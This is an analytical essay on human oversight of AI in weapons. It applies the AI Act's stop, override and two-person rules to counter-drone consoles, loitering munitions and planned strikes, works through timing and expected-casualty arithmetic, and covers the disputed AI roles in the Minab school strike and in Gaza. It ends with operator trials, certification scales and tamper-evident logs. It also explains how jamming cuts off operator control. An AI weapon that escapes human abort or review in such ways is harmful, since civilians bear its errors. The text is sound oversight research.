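An operator who spots a wrong label, such as a false airliner code, still has to act before the weapon does. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for people to be able to stop a system and override its output, and for one kind of AI it requires two people to check the output before anyone acts on it. Stopping a system helps only if it is safe once stopped. Overriding takes time and often a radio link, and double-checking takes people, all of which may be scarce during an attack.

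### When stopping is the dangerous act

The same stop button has very different effects on different systems:

| System | What happens after someone stops it | Is the stopped state safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Applications wait until a person reads them | Yes, apart from the delay |
| Autopilot | The aircraft flies on, and a pilot takes the controls | Only if the pilot is ready |
| Loitering munition | An armed drone stays in the air on a limited battery | Only if it has somewhere harmless to go |
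| Counter-drone console under attack | The attack drones keep coming | Only if something else can stop them |

Pilots can disconnect an autopilot because they are trained and already at the controls. The handover can still go wrong, as it did on Air France Flight 447.

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. The drone still carries its warhead after the operator aborts an attack. It can fly home, keep circling or dive into the ground, but its designers have to make sure that the ground there is empty. If the operator aborts in the last second over a town, the drone may explode one street further on. The abort control should therefore show where the weapon will go.

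A worse problem with the console is that its stop button halts fire against every track. Suppose the console is tracking four objects, all labelled hostile, and the operator realises that one is a light aircraft. Pressing the button would save the aircraft but leave the base open to the other three. The operator should instead block fire against that single track and keep the full stop for a failure of the classifier. The button could show a live count, such as "3 hostile tracks still inbound", so that the operator sees the risk of pressing it without needing a second press.

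A rough calculation shows why the maker can't choose one safe state in advance. Suppose a mistaken shot would kill *M* people and a hostile drone that got through would kill *H*. If the probability that the track is hostile is *p*, and every shot hits, firing kills (1 − *p*)*M* people on average and holding fire kills *pH*. Holding fire is less deadly if *p* is below *M*/(*M* + *H*).

With ten people in the building under attack, the threshold for firing depends heavily on what else the track could be. If it might be a light aircraft with four people on board, the operator should fire when the probability that it is hostile exceeds 4/14, or 29%. If it might be an airliner with 150 on board, the threshold is 150/160, or about 94%. If the airliner is the alternative and the track is labeled "hostile, 94%", firing and holding fire would lead to about the same number of expected deaths.

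Humanitarian law doesn't add up soldiers' and civilians' lives like this, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target first, so the sum is not a rule for when to fire. But the sum does show that stopping a weapon can be far from safe, and that an operator can't tell how unsafe stopping is without knowing the next most likely label.

Planned attacks are much easier to stop because, until the launch, they have a safe state, which is not to launch. A building on a target list will usually still be there tomorrow, so planners who have doubts can stop and lose little. The stop clause in Article 14 fits this case almost as well as it fits the hiring tool, but it fits less well if the target is a missile launcher that is about to drive away.

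### Forty seconds

A drone that flies at 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour) covers 2 kilometres in 40 seconds. If the console classifies it at that distance, everything else has to happen within those 40 seconds. The times for each step below are illustrative:

| | Slow drone (50 m/s), interceptor drone | Fast drone (100 m/s), interceptor drone | Fast drone (100 m/s), gun |
|---|---|---|---|
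| Time until the drone arrives | 40 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Console displays the track and label | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Operator reads the screen | 7 s | 7 s | 7 s |
| Operator decides | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Interceptor launches and flies, or gun aims and fires | 15 s | 15 s | 2 s |
| **Time left** | **10 s** | **10 s too late** | **3 s** |

The operator has ten seconds to spare against the slow drone and could use them to check the camera again or call the commander. If the operator doesn't use them, the interceptor meets the drone about 500 metres from the base. The operator can also recall the interceptor during most of its flight.

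The interceptor drone reaches the fast drone too late, so the operator has to use the gun, whose shots can't be recalled. Doubling the drone's speed therefore removes most of the operator's spare time before firing and any chance to reverse the decision afterwards.

A single operator needs 12 seconds to read and decide on each target. If the console classifies two slow drones at the same moment, the second interceptor arrives after 3 + 12 + 12 + 15 = 42 seconds, two seconds too late. On these assumptions, one person in Approve mode can't defend the base with interceptor drones against even two simultaneous attackers.

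Veto mode doesn't give the operator more time to think. If the console counts down 12 seconds before it fires, the operator has only those 12 seconds to read and decide, and with two tracks both countdowns run at once. The commander's choice of mode mostly determines which mistake an overloaded operator will make. In Approve mode, a drone the operator hasn't reviewed in time gets through, while in Veto mode the console fires at any track the operator hasn't reviewed, whatever it is.

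Better sensors would help more than a better display. If the console could classify the slow drone at 4 kilometres, the operator would gain 40 seconds, whereas a perfect display could save only part of the 12 seconds that reading and deciding take. But a drone twice as far away looks half as large on camera, so the earlier classification may be less reliable.

An operator who knows the target label is wrong can still be too late to stop the weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI-enabled weapon selects a target because of faulty sensors and the operator can't override it in time. This could happen even if the override control worked perfectly. Article 14's override clause sets no minimum time for the operator to act, so a military version would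 need one, measured from when the operator can see the evidence rather than when the software first has it.

### When the link goes down

If the radio link is jammed, the operator can't stop or override the weapon. Jamming usually cuts the video too, so the operator can no longer see whether there is a reason to stop. How much this matters depends on how much longer the weapon will fly. An interceptor that loses its link five seconds into a 15-second flight is beyond anyone's control for the remaining ten seconds. A loitering munition could fly uncontrolled for half an hour.

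Both sides in the war in Ukraine routinely jam each other's drones, which can cut the link between operator and weapon. Some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. The operator keeps the video feed and the ability to abort, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Other drones carry software that lets them continue towards a target without a link. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that such a weapon may switch between a mode in which a human authorises the attack and one in which the AI carries it out. A form that lists the weapon as "human in the loop" would then be accurate for only part of the flight.

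Ukrainian drone manufacturers seem wary of automatic targeting. One developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. According to the article, the Ukrainian drone companies interviewed leave the final decision to strike to a person because of the risk of killing civilians. The article also cites Pentagon data in which Maven, the US military's AI targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

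This evidence is limited because missing a camouflaged tank is a different error from hitting a school bus. The Maven figures also come from a 2024 report, so newer software may do much better. But an enemy can jam and camouflage at the same time, so onboard software may have to take over in the conditions where it makes the most mistakes.

Designers have to decide beforehand what the weapon does when the link fails. Directive 3000.09 limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets that an operator has already selected, so they may not pick new ones after losing contact. But it leaves open whether an interceptor already in the air, and still within its intended time and area, should carry on or turn away. One sensible rule would have the interceptor continue if the operator had confirmed the target on camera before the link failed, and turn away if only the classifier had labelled it.

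An enemy who worked out this rule could jam the link and make every unconfirmed interceptor turn back. In civilian systems, by contrast, returning to a safe state when the signal is lost is usually the cautious choice, because nobody gains from triggering that response.

### Two people for every identification

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watch list. Under the European Commission's current text, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

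The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but the exception applies only where the two-person check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. It covers police and border forces, which are the most obvious users of such systems and can do the most harm with a false match. A military version with a similar exception would be nearly worthless, since an army could call the check disproportionate in any war.

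The word "separately" matters because a second person who can see that a colleague has already approved the match may simply agree. Suppose each of two checkers would wrongly approve 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of false matches, but if the second checker copies the first, the figure stays at 10%.

Two operators with separate screens could check a track at the same time, so the second check would add almost no delay. But it would also block more correct shots. If each operator independently makes the mistake of refusing to fire on 5% of hostile drones, at least one of them will refuse in 9.75% of cases, and the base has no time to settle the disagreement. In last-second defence, a two-person rule would therefore prevent some mistaken shots but let more drones through. That may be worthwhile when airliners are nearby, but probably not when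 birds are the only other things in the sky.

Wrongly refusing a target in a planned strike does very little harm, because the analysts review the target again while the aircraft attacks something else.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in one picture, then helps commanders choose targets and weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

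That is one target every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target, and that mistakes will follow. He may well be right about what happened, but many people can work in parallel, so each could spend more than 86 seconds on a target.

If two people each spent ten minutes checking every target, a thousand targets would take 333 hours of work. Finishing within 24 hours would require about 14 people working at any one time, or 42 across three eight-hour shifts. If each check took an hour, 83 people would be needed at a time. By Klare's account, the US then struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. At that average pace, the ten-minute checks would require only five people at a time.

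These numbers are small for the US military. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that thousands of people gather intelligence and build its target lists. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Two human checks that took 20 minutes in total would still leave most of the time saved.

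Finding people who can do the job is harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, describes targeting as a dying career field and says he could barely fill targeting posts in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A trainee rushed into the job would satisfy a two-person rule unless the rule also kept Article 14(5)'s requirement for competence and authority.

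Some targets appear at short notice. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule for AI-recommended strikes above a certain threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm. Each unit would write down the threshold, the second person's rank and the longest delay the check may cause. This is more realistic than checking every strike twice, but it relies on the first estimate of civilian harm being about right. If the software has labelled a school as a barracks, the estimate might be too low to trigger the second check.

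### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts go as high as 175. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that the US has not officially acknowledged responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

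The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, so any account of the strike is provisional. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the findings in April and that US Central Command then held onto it, according to a July report on KEYT.

Most reports trace the mistake to the official target database, which still listed the building as part of a military site it no longer belonged to. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry.

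The dispute is about what AI had to do with it:

- Albergotti's sources blame people. They say the compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades, and that analysts missed public information about the school.
- Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, wrote in April that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had almost certainly identified the school as a target while working inside Maven.
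- The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it helps to identify points of interest.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision.

Several of these accounts could be true at once. Maven could have recommended a site that analysts had wrongly listed years earlier, and a person could then have approved it. Küsters and Conradie's version fits the other reports least well.

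There seems to have been enough time to check the target. Albergotti describes the compound as a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, and says human reviewers would normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but nobody outside the military knows whether anyone used it here. A version of Article 14(5) would at least have made that check compulsory.

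A second reviewer might not have saved the school, however. If both reviewers had relied on the old database entry, both would have confirmed a military building. For planned strikes, "separately" should therefore mean separate evidence as well as separate people. One reviewer could work from the target file while the other started with a recent satellite image and an internet search. According to Albergotti, the images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school.

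In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos describes how convincing several sources can be when they agree. During a 2009 battle in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement. He gave permission to fire, his men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped, though he still wants a person to make the decision.

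The US has moved in this direction since Minab. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that planners have to do more to refresh a target before a strike. But Maven can't correct the official database, so an outdated entry could still mislead the next person who uses it, even after Maven flags it and a planner drops the target.

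The US also has fewer people whose job is to object. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ended its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. The programme had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) says the Pentagon then developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Even if such an assistant were very good at finding a school in a business directory, it couldn't be one of the two checkers under Article 14(5), which requires natural persons.

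### Twenty seconds per name

Israel's use of AI in Gaza bears more directly on double-checking because one of its systems, Lavender, reportedly proposed individual people as targets, and people are closer than buildings to what Article 14(5) covers. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and the news site Local Call reported, from interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that staff relied on such target lists on a large scale. The Cove cites reports that staff approved recommendations after about 20 seconds.

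The Israeli military disputes this. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and that the published figures are "baseless in fact". Outsiders can't determine who is right because neither side's evidence is open to inspection.

The figures are disputed, but they still help to show how much work a real check would take. The reports put the list at up to 37,000 names. Two ten-minute checks of each name would take about 12,300 hours, or a little over six weeks for 50 people working 40 hours a week. That is a lot of work, but an army that plans to use such a list for months could do it. If one name in ten was wrong, as in some of the disputed estimates, the checkers would be looking for up to 3,700 people who shouldn't be on the list.

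In twenty seconds, an analyst can read a name and notice that it is a man's, but doesn't have time to open the evidence behind the match. If the Israeli account is right and analysts do much more than this, a record of the time they spent on each name would be the easiest way to show it.

Küsters and Conradie argue that the US and Israel both nominally satisfy the human-in-the-loop requirement, while incentives, speed and volume make real control unlikely. They are too confident about some details of Minab, but the arithmetic supports part of their case. Both countries have enough time to check planned strikes properly, but someone has to decide to use it.

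### Deciding before the launch

None of this helps much with a drone 20 seconds away. The usual reply is that people can control the weapon earlier, by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long. The commander of the console could permit Veto mode only against fast objects, only over the fields north of the base and only for 15 minutes.

There is also a philosophical case for weapons that nobody supervises in real time. A gunner can't call back a shell, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason alone. On this view, people make their moral judgement when they choose the weapon and its limits, and they remain responsible for results they could have foreseen. If they chose carefully and the weapon stays within those limits, watching it afterwards adds little. A frightened operator with three seconds to decide might even do worse than a commander who considered the decision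 the day before.

The best objection is that conditions change after the launch. A shell lands soon after a gunner picks the target, but an autonomous weapon may pick its target half an hour after launch, by which time a family may have driven into the area. The commander's decision, however careful, was based on conditions before the family arrived.

The three limits also differ in reliability. A clock can enforce a time limit, and navigation equipment can enforce an area limit unless an enemy interferes with its signals. But a limit on the type of target depends on the classifier. "Attack only hostile drones" protects a hobbyist's quadcopter only if the software can tell the two apart. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI can quickly get worse outside its training conditions, as when a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If the classifier fails, so does the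 limit, and a commander who relied on that limit has no backup.

How long a decision stays valid depends on how quickly something new can arrive. Suppose the commander checks the radar and sees no civilian aircraft within 10 kilometres of the zone. A light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second could reach the edge of the zone in 167 seconds, so the check supports a permission of less than three minutes. After that, somebody has to check again, because any longer permission, such as one lasting all night, relies on a guess about who will be flying.

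Over the open sea, the same commander might see 100 kilometres in every direction and could reasonably grant almost half an hour. Even Ramos, who opposes taking people out of lethal decisions in ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. At the edge of a town, however, a teenager can launch a quadcopter from a garden inside the zone a second after the commander has checked it. No limit that the commander sets beforehand can replace an operator who sees the quadcopter take off.

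## Can a weapon interface be tested and certified as a flight deck is?

An operator can protect the teenager's quadcopter only by noticing it and blocking the shot in time. Operators may fail to do so even with a clear display and a working block button, so testers have to put them in front of the console and count their mistakes.

### Checklists and trials

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check a system against Article 14 of the AI Act. In the first, an auditor would use a checklist with items such as whether the overseers have been trained on the system's limits and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In the second, an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty output, intervened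 when necessary and overrode the decisions that needed overriding.

A checklist takes little effort to apply, but a console that shows only "hostile, 94%" could pass all three items. A longer list wouldn't solve this, because an auditor could always add more items about an operator's skills or the length of a shift. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since its makers can always argue afterwards that it was the best possible.

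Trials are expensive and need people who know how to run them. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a trial after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a trial when a checklist leaves doubt. For weapons, it would make more sense to hold a trial in every case and use the checklist to decide whether a console is ready for one.

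Some legal requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. In a simulation, examiners know which drones are hostile, but two lawyers could disagree about whether the expected harm to nearby houses was excessive. Examiners could still test whether the operator noticed the houses and called the commander.

### A trial for the console

Suppose an army recruits 20 operators for the trial. As in a flight-deck evaluation, they should resemble the eventual users, which rules out the maker's test staff. Each operator faces simulated attacks in both Approve mode and Veto mode, some in fog or with a jammed link, and some at the end of a long shift.

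The examiners mix wrong labels in with the right ones. They should take the wrong labels from recordings of the classifier's real mistakes, because invented ones could be far too easy or too hard to spot. Wrong labels should also be rare. If every third label were wrong, the operators would probably check each track much more carefully than on an ordinary night.

The examiners then measure:

- the share of wrong labels that operators catch before the weapon fires
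- the share of correct labels that they refuse by mistake
- the time from when the evidence appears on the screen to when the operator's decision takes effect

Invented results for 1,000 tracks show why all three matter:

| | Original screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels caught, out of 20 | 8 | 17 |
| Correct labels refused, out of 980 | 10 | 39 |
| Typical time per decision | 8 s | 12 s |

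The redesigned screen prevents nine more mistaken shots, but operators also refuse 29 more shots at hostile drones, or about three for each mistaken shot prevented. That may be acceptable near an airport but not at a remote base with no other defence. The four extra seconds hardly matter against one slow drone, but they add up when several arrive together. The army therefore needs to set limits for mistaken shots, refused shots and delay before seeing the results.

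The test also needs to include enough wrong labels. Suppose operators must catch at least 90% of them to pass. Operators who catch only 80% on average would still have an 11% chance of catching all of them in a test with ten wrong labels. To show with 95% confidence that their true rate is at least 90%, they would have to catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46.

If one label in 50 is wrong, a trial needs 1,450 tracks to include 29 wrong labels. At 12 seconds per track, that is almost five hours of decisions, or about 15 minutes for each of the 20 operators. A real trial would need more decisions, because this calculation assumes they are independent, and one careless operator may miss several wrong labels for the same reason. The trial would involve far more people than the three to five crews in a flight-deck evaluation, but a decision about a drone takes much less time to repeat than an airliner's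 approach.

The examiners should also run the same tracks through the classifier alone. If the operators' final decisions are no better than the classifier's, the oversight is nominal, even if the operators looked busy. No simulator can make people fear for their lives, so even a good result shows only how operators perform when they are safe.

### What Airbus engineers tried on paper

A trial of operators won't show why the classifier made its mistakes. Engineers need a separate process for developing and checking the software. De Cacqueray and colleagues, Airbus defence engineers, applied a draft civil process of this kind to two hypothetical military systems.

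The process comes from ED-324, a planned standard for machine learning in aviation. Engineers draw it as a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, they specify what the model must do, collect data, train the model and check it. In the second, they build the model into the aircraft's software and hardware and check it again. The study covers the first V.

One system helps a tanker refuel other aircraft in flight by finding them in camera images. The engineers first list the conditions it must handle: F-15 and F-16 fighters, clear or cloudy skies, and flights over sea or desert. They refine this list into an *operational design domain*, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work and is tested. For example, they divide "clear or cloudy" into sunny mornings, sunny afternoons, cloudy mornings and cloudy afternoons, and each must supply a quarter of the images in most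 of the datasets. Real flight videos don't cover every condition, so a simulator generates the missing images.

The other system is a target recogniser on a surveillance drone. It searches infrared images for vehicles, military infrastructure and weapons, and passes its findings to an operator, who decides what to do. In the training data and most of the test data, 16% of the images contain no target and 10% contain decoys. In one robustness test, 40% contain decoys.

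De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the process could be applied to both systems. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they used invented examples and report no test results. Airbus also has an interest in the standard. An Airbus employee and a Thales employee chair the group writing it, according to *WG-114*, a page from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. The standard was still a draft in October, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors has the same target date.

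The target-recognition example also shows how an outside reviewer could help by catching omissions. The system's requirements include desert regions, but the more detailed list of environments has only snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and towns. The lists are just illustrations, so the gap may not matter here, but in a real project it could lead to a recogniser that was never trained or tested on desert scenes.

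### Conditions that an enemy can change

Secrecy made the operating conditions hard to define in both examples. If a customer can't tell the engineers where or how it will use the system, the engineers may collect the wrong images. The test can then miss the problem because the test images omit the same conditions. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest involving the customer in the training and generating synthetic images, but a simulator can only reproduce conditions its programmers know about.

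The target recogniser faces an additional problem because an enemy can use decoys or jam its infrared sensor. An enemy who learns that a recogniser handles one kind of decoy will try another, whereas fog doesn't adapt to an airliner's camera. The battlefield also changes quickly, which can leave the model out of date. The study recommends training and testing against deliberate deception, along with frequent updates.

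An operational design domain for the console should also include the operator. It could state, for example, that the maker has tested the console with up to ten tracks per operator, on shifts of up to six hours and with a working camera. If an attack exceeds those limits, the commander at least knows that nobody has shown that the oversight works under those conditions.

### Why target recognition got the lowest grade

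De Cacqueray and colleagues gave the refuelling system *design assurance level* D and the target recogniser level E. These levels set how rigorously engineers must develop an aircraft function, according to the harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety. A network that finds an F-16 for a tanker would therefore need more rigorous development than one that tells a drone operator that a vehicle is a missile launcher.

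The grade makes sense under aviation's rules because the recogniser doesn't fly the drone and a person decides what to do with its output. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend the full process for such a system, since the mission depends on it.

But the underlying scale starts from the safety of the aircraft. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the American version:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | How often it may happen, on average |
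|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

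Manufacturers should also consider people outside the aircraft "where relevant", but the FAA's examples concern people close to an aircraft on the ground, such as a mechanic who could get an electric shock. That focus is reasonable for airliners, which don't select targets. For a weapon, it can leave out the people a wrong identification is most likely to kill, such as a family whose car a camera has mistaken for an army truck. De Cacqueray and colleagues don't discuss those people, so this criticism of using the scale for weapons is not a finding of their study.

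The operator should count as a safeguard against the recogniser's mistakes only to the extent that a trial shows operators catch them. If operators catch 85% of wrong labels, the remaining 15% still reach the weapon. Someone could defend level E on the grounds that the operator is supposed to catch these mistakes, but Boeing relied on a similar assumption about pilots when it assessed MCAS.

### A scale that counts everyone

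A better scale would consider anyone whom a wrong identification could harm, and follow the error from the label through the operator's decision to the result. It might change the grades like this:

| Error | Possible harm | Grade for aircraft safety | Grade if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling camera loses the receiving aircraft | Slightly more work for the crew | D | D |
| Recogniser labels a school bus as a missile launcher | Many deaths on the ground | E | A |
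| Recogniser overlooks a real missile launcher | Deaths among friendly troops | E | A or B |
| Recogniser labels a rock as a tank | A wasted weapon | E | E, if nobody is near the rock |

The third row matters because a scale that counted only mistaken attacks would favour a recogniser that hardly ever found a target.

The civil limits on how often failures may occur would be much harder to copy. Suppose the console tracks 100 harmless objects a day and labels one in 1,000 of them hostile, and the operator catches nine out of ten of these errors. The console would then fire at something harmless about once every 100 days. If one in 100 of those shots killed somebody, each console would make a fatal mistake about every 27 years, and an army with 1,000 consoles would make one about every ten days. The rate per console is about 40 times what the FAA allows for a hazardous failure.

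Armies are unlikely to meet the civil limits, so they would need their own. A limit per engagement would work better than one per hour, because a console may go months without an attack. Armies would have to set separate limits for mistaken shots and missed attackers, and someone senior would have to sign off on both.

The US military already has a broader scale in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). A Department of Defense page includes the public among the people system safety covers. The standard's severity table, reproduced in slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, puts a possible death in the top category, while the FAA's top class generally starts at two deaths.

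The standard also grades software by how far people can intervene. According to other NDIA slides, its most demanding category covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nobody can detect a problem and step in to prevent an accident. An interceptor with a jammed link seems to fit this category. Veto mode might too, if a trial showed that operators rarely managed to block a wrong shot before the countdown ended.

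This scale would be a better starting point for weapons than the civil one, but it has two weaknesses. Its stated aim is to protect people from *accidental* death, but an operator who shoots at the wrong target has fired deliberately, so an army should state that a wrong identification counts as an accident. The standard also defines acceptable risk as whatever the designated authority will accept without further safeguards, so the result depends heavily on who that authority is.

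### Who would judge?

| Judge | What it examines | When | Main weakness for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation authority | The product and how crews perform with it | Before approval | Little experience of targets or enemies |
| Market surveillance authority under the AI Act | Whether a product meets the Act | Mostly after it is on the market | No access to secret military data |
| ISO auditor | How an organisation manages its work | Before certification and at intervals | Doesn't test the product, and the maker pays |
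| Defence ministry | Its own weapon | Before use and after changes | Buys and uses what it judges |

The ministry knows the most about the threat and can see the classified data, which is a good reason to let it run the tests. It also has the most to lose from a failed test, especially if soldiers are waiting for the weapon. *Borrowing from Airworthiness*, a Canadian Forces College paper, proposes using ideas from airworthiness to achieve meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. The most useful idea to borrow may be an authority that can refuse approval and does not answer to the officials buying the weapon.

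Senior reviews in the United States also take place inside the Department of Defense. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 created a working group to help with them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The group may make the reviews more thorough without making them independent.

An ally could run the trial instead. Its examiners could have the necessary security clearances and would not be responsible for delivering the weapon on time. But they might be lenient with a country that will soon test one of their own weapons, and some governments would refuse to show even an ally where a classifier fails.

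### What a weapons review can examine

According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design IV* (2026), teams of lawyers, engineers and operational experts in Europe carry out the weapons reviews that Additional Protocol I requires, starting while the weapon is still a concept. In the Future Combat Air System programme, lawyers had to approve major design choices, including the degree of autonomy, the sensors and the limits on engagements, before they became final. The programme's fighter project has since failed, so there will be no combat record to judge this approach by.

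Early reviews are valuable because changing a drawing is much cheaper than changing a finished console. But reviewers judge whether the weapon is lawful, and a confusing display doesn't necessarily make it unlawful. They might approve the console without learning how many wrong labels its operators catch.

The Lieber Institute article describes a move towards combining simulations, live exercises and teams that play the enemy, with legal observers present. If operators in an oversight trial cancelled only four out of ten attacks after the target turned out to be civilian, those observers would have good reason to restrict where the console may be used or to insist on a better screen.

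### Certifying the weapon instead of the operator

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that the emphasis should be on "meaningful human certification" rather than human control. She reasons that people make many mistakes under time pressure, and that giving them a last-second decision doesn't prevent those mistakes.

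She gives two examples. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq had little time to decide and mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones. They shot both down, killing all 26 people on board, and one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999, the planners of an American air strike in Belgrade had plenty of time, but faulty maps and a poor review produced the wrong coordinates. The aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy, killing three journalists.

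Cummings wants certification at two levels. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and under what conditions. The maker and the military would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019, she judged that weapons using machine learning were far from passing for moving targets. She would also end the American policy that protects weapon makers from liability for battlefield accidents.

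Her demand for proof is the strongest part of the proposal, since an army that can't show that its weapon works well shouldn't let it choose targets. But whether the weapon is "better than a human" depends on which human it is compared with. If the maker compares it with a tired operator who sees only "hostile, 94%", a mediocre weapon could look better. The comparison should use rested, trained operators with the best available screen, and include an operator and machine working as a team.

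The proof would also take many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier mislabels fewer than one harmless object in 1,000, it would have to label about 3,000 harmless objects in a row without an error. A computer can replay that many recordings quickly, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the recordings.

Certification wouldn't have prevented the embassy bombing either, because a person had approved the wrong building. Cummings accepts this, but says it is at least clear who is accountable for such mistakes. Clear accountability does more to help investigators after a strike than to protect the people in the building. Certification and human control can also work together. For example, an authority could certify Veto mode only after operators have shown that they can block its mistakes.

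Cummings wanted international certification standards, but these still look distant. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, the 128 member states couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules for autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). For now, certification is up to individual countries or groups of allies.

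### Records that survive secrecy

A certificate is based on predictions, so someone has to check them against what happens in use. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten if someone has died.

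The general logging rule doesn't specify that the system must record what the overseer saw. Only remote biometric identification has a detailed list, which includes the people who verified each match. A weapon needs a detailed list too. For each engagement, the console should record:

- the sensor data, the label and the confidence figure
- exactly what the operator's screen showed, including any warnings
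- every action by the operator and commander, with the time
- the mode, the state of the link and the software version

The Lieber Institute article describes logs that contain sensor inputs, the software's decisions, operators' commands and the system's state. It doesn't mention recording what the display showed. Without that record, investigators couldn't tell whether an operator ignored a warning or was never shown one. Keeping the logs for six months would also be too short for a weapon, since the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab school nine months after the strike.

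The cost of logging is a problem for cheap weapons. The Lieber Institute article contrasts the demands of complex logs with disposable drones that cost about €499. The console could keep most of the record, because its interceptors report to it while the link holds. If an enemy jams the link, the last seconds of data may be lost with the interceptor.

An army can't publish these logs, but it can make them hard to alter without detection. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each log file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the console sent the codes to an outside inspector every hour, the logs could stay secret on the base. After an incident, a security-cleared inspector could recalculate the codes and see whether anyone had edited the files. This check wouldn't reveal an entry that was false when it was written, so the console has to write the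 log automatically.

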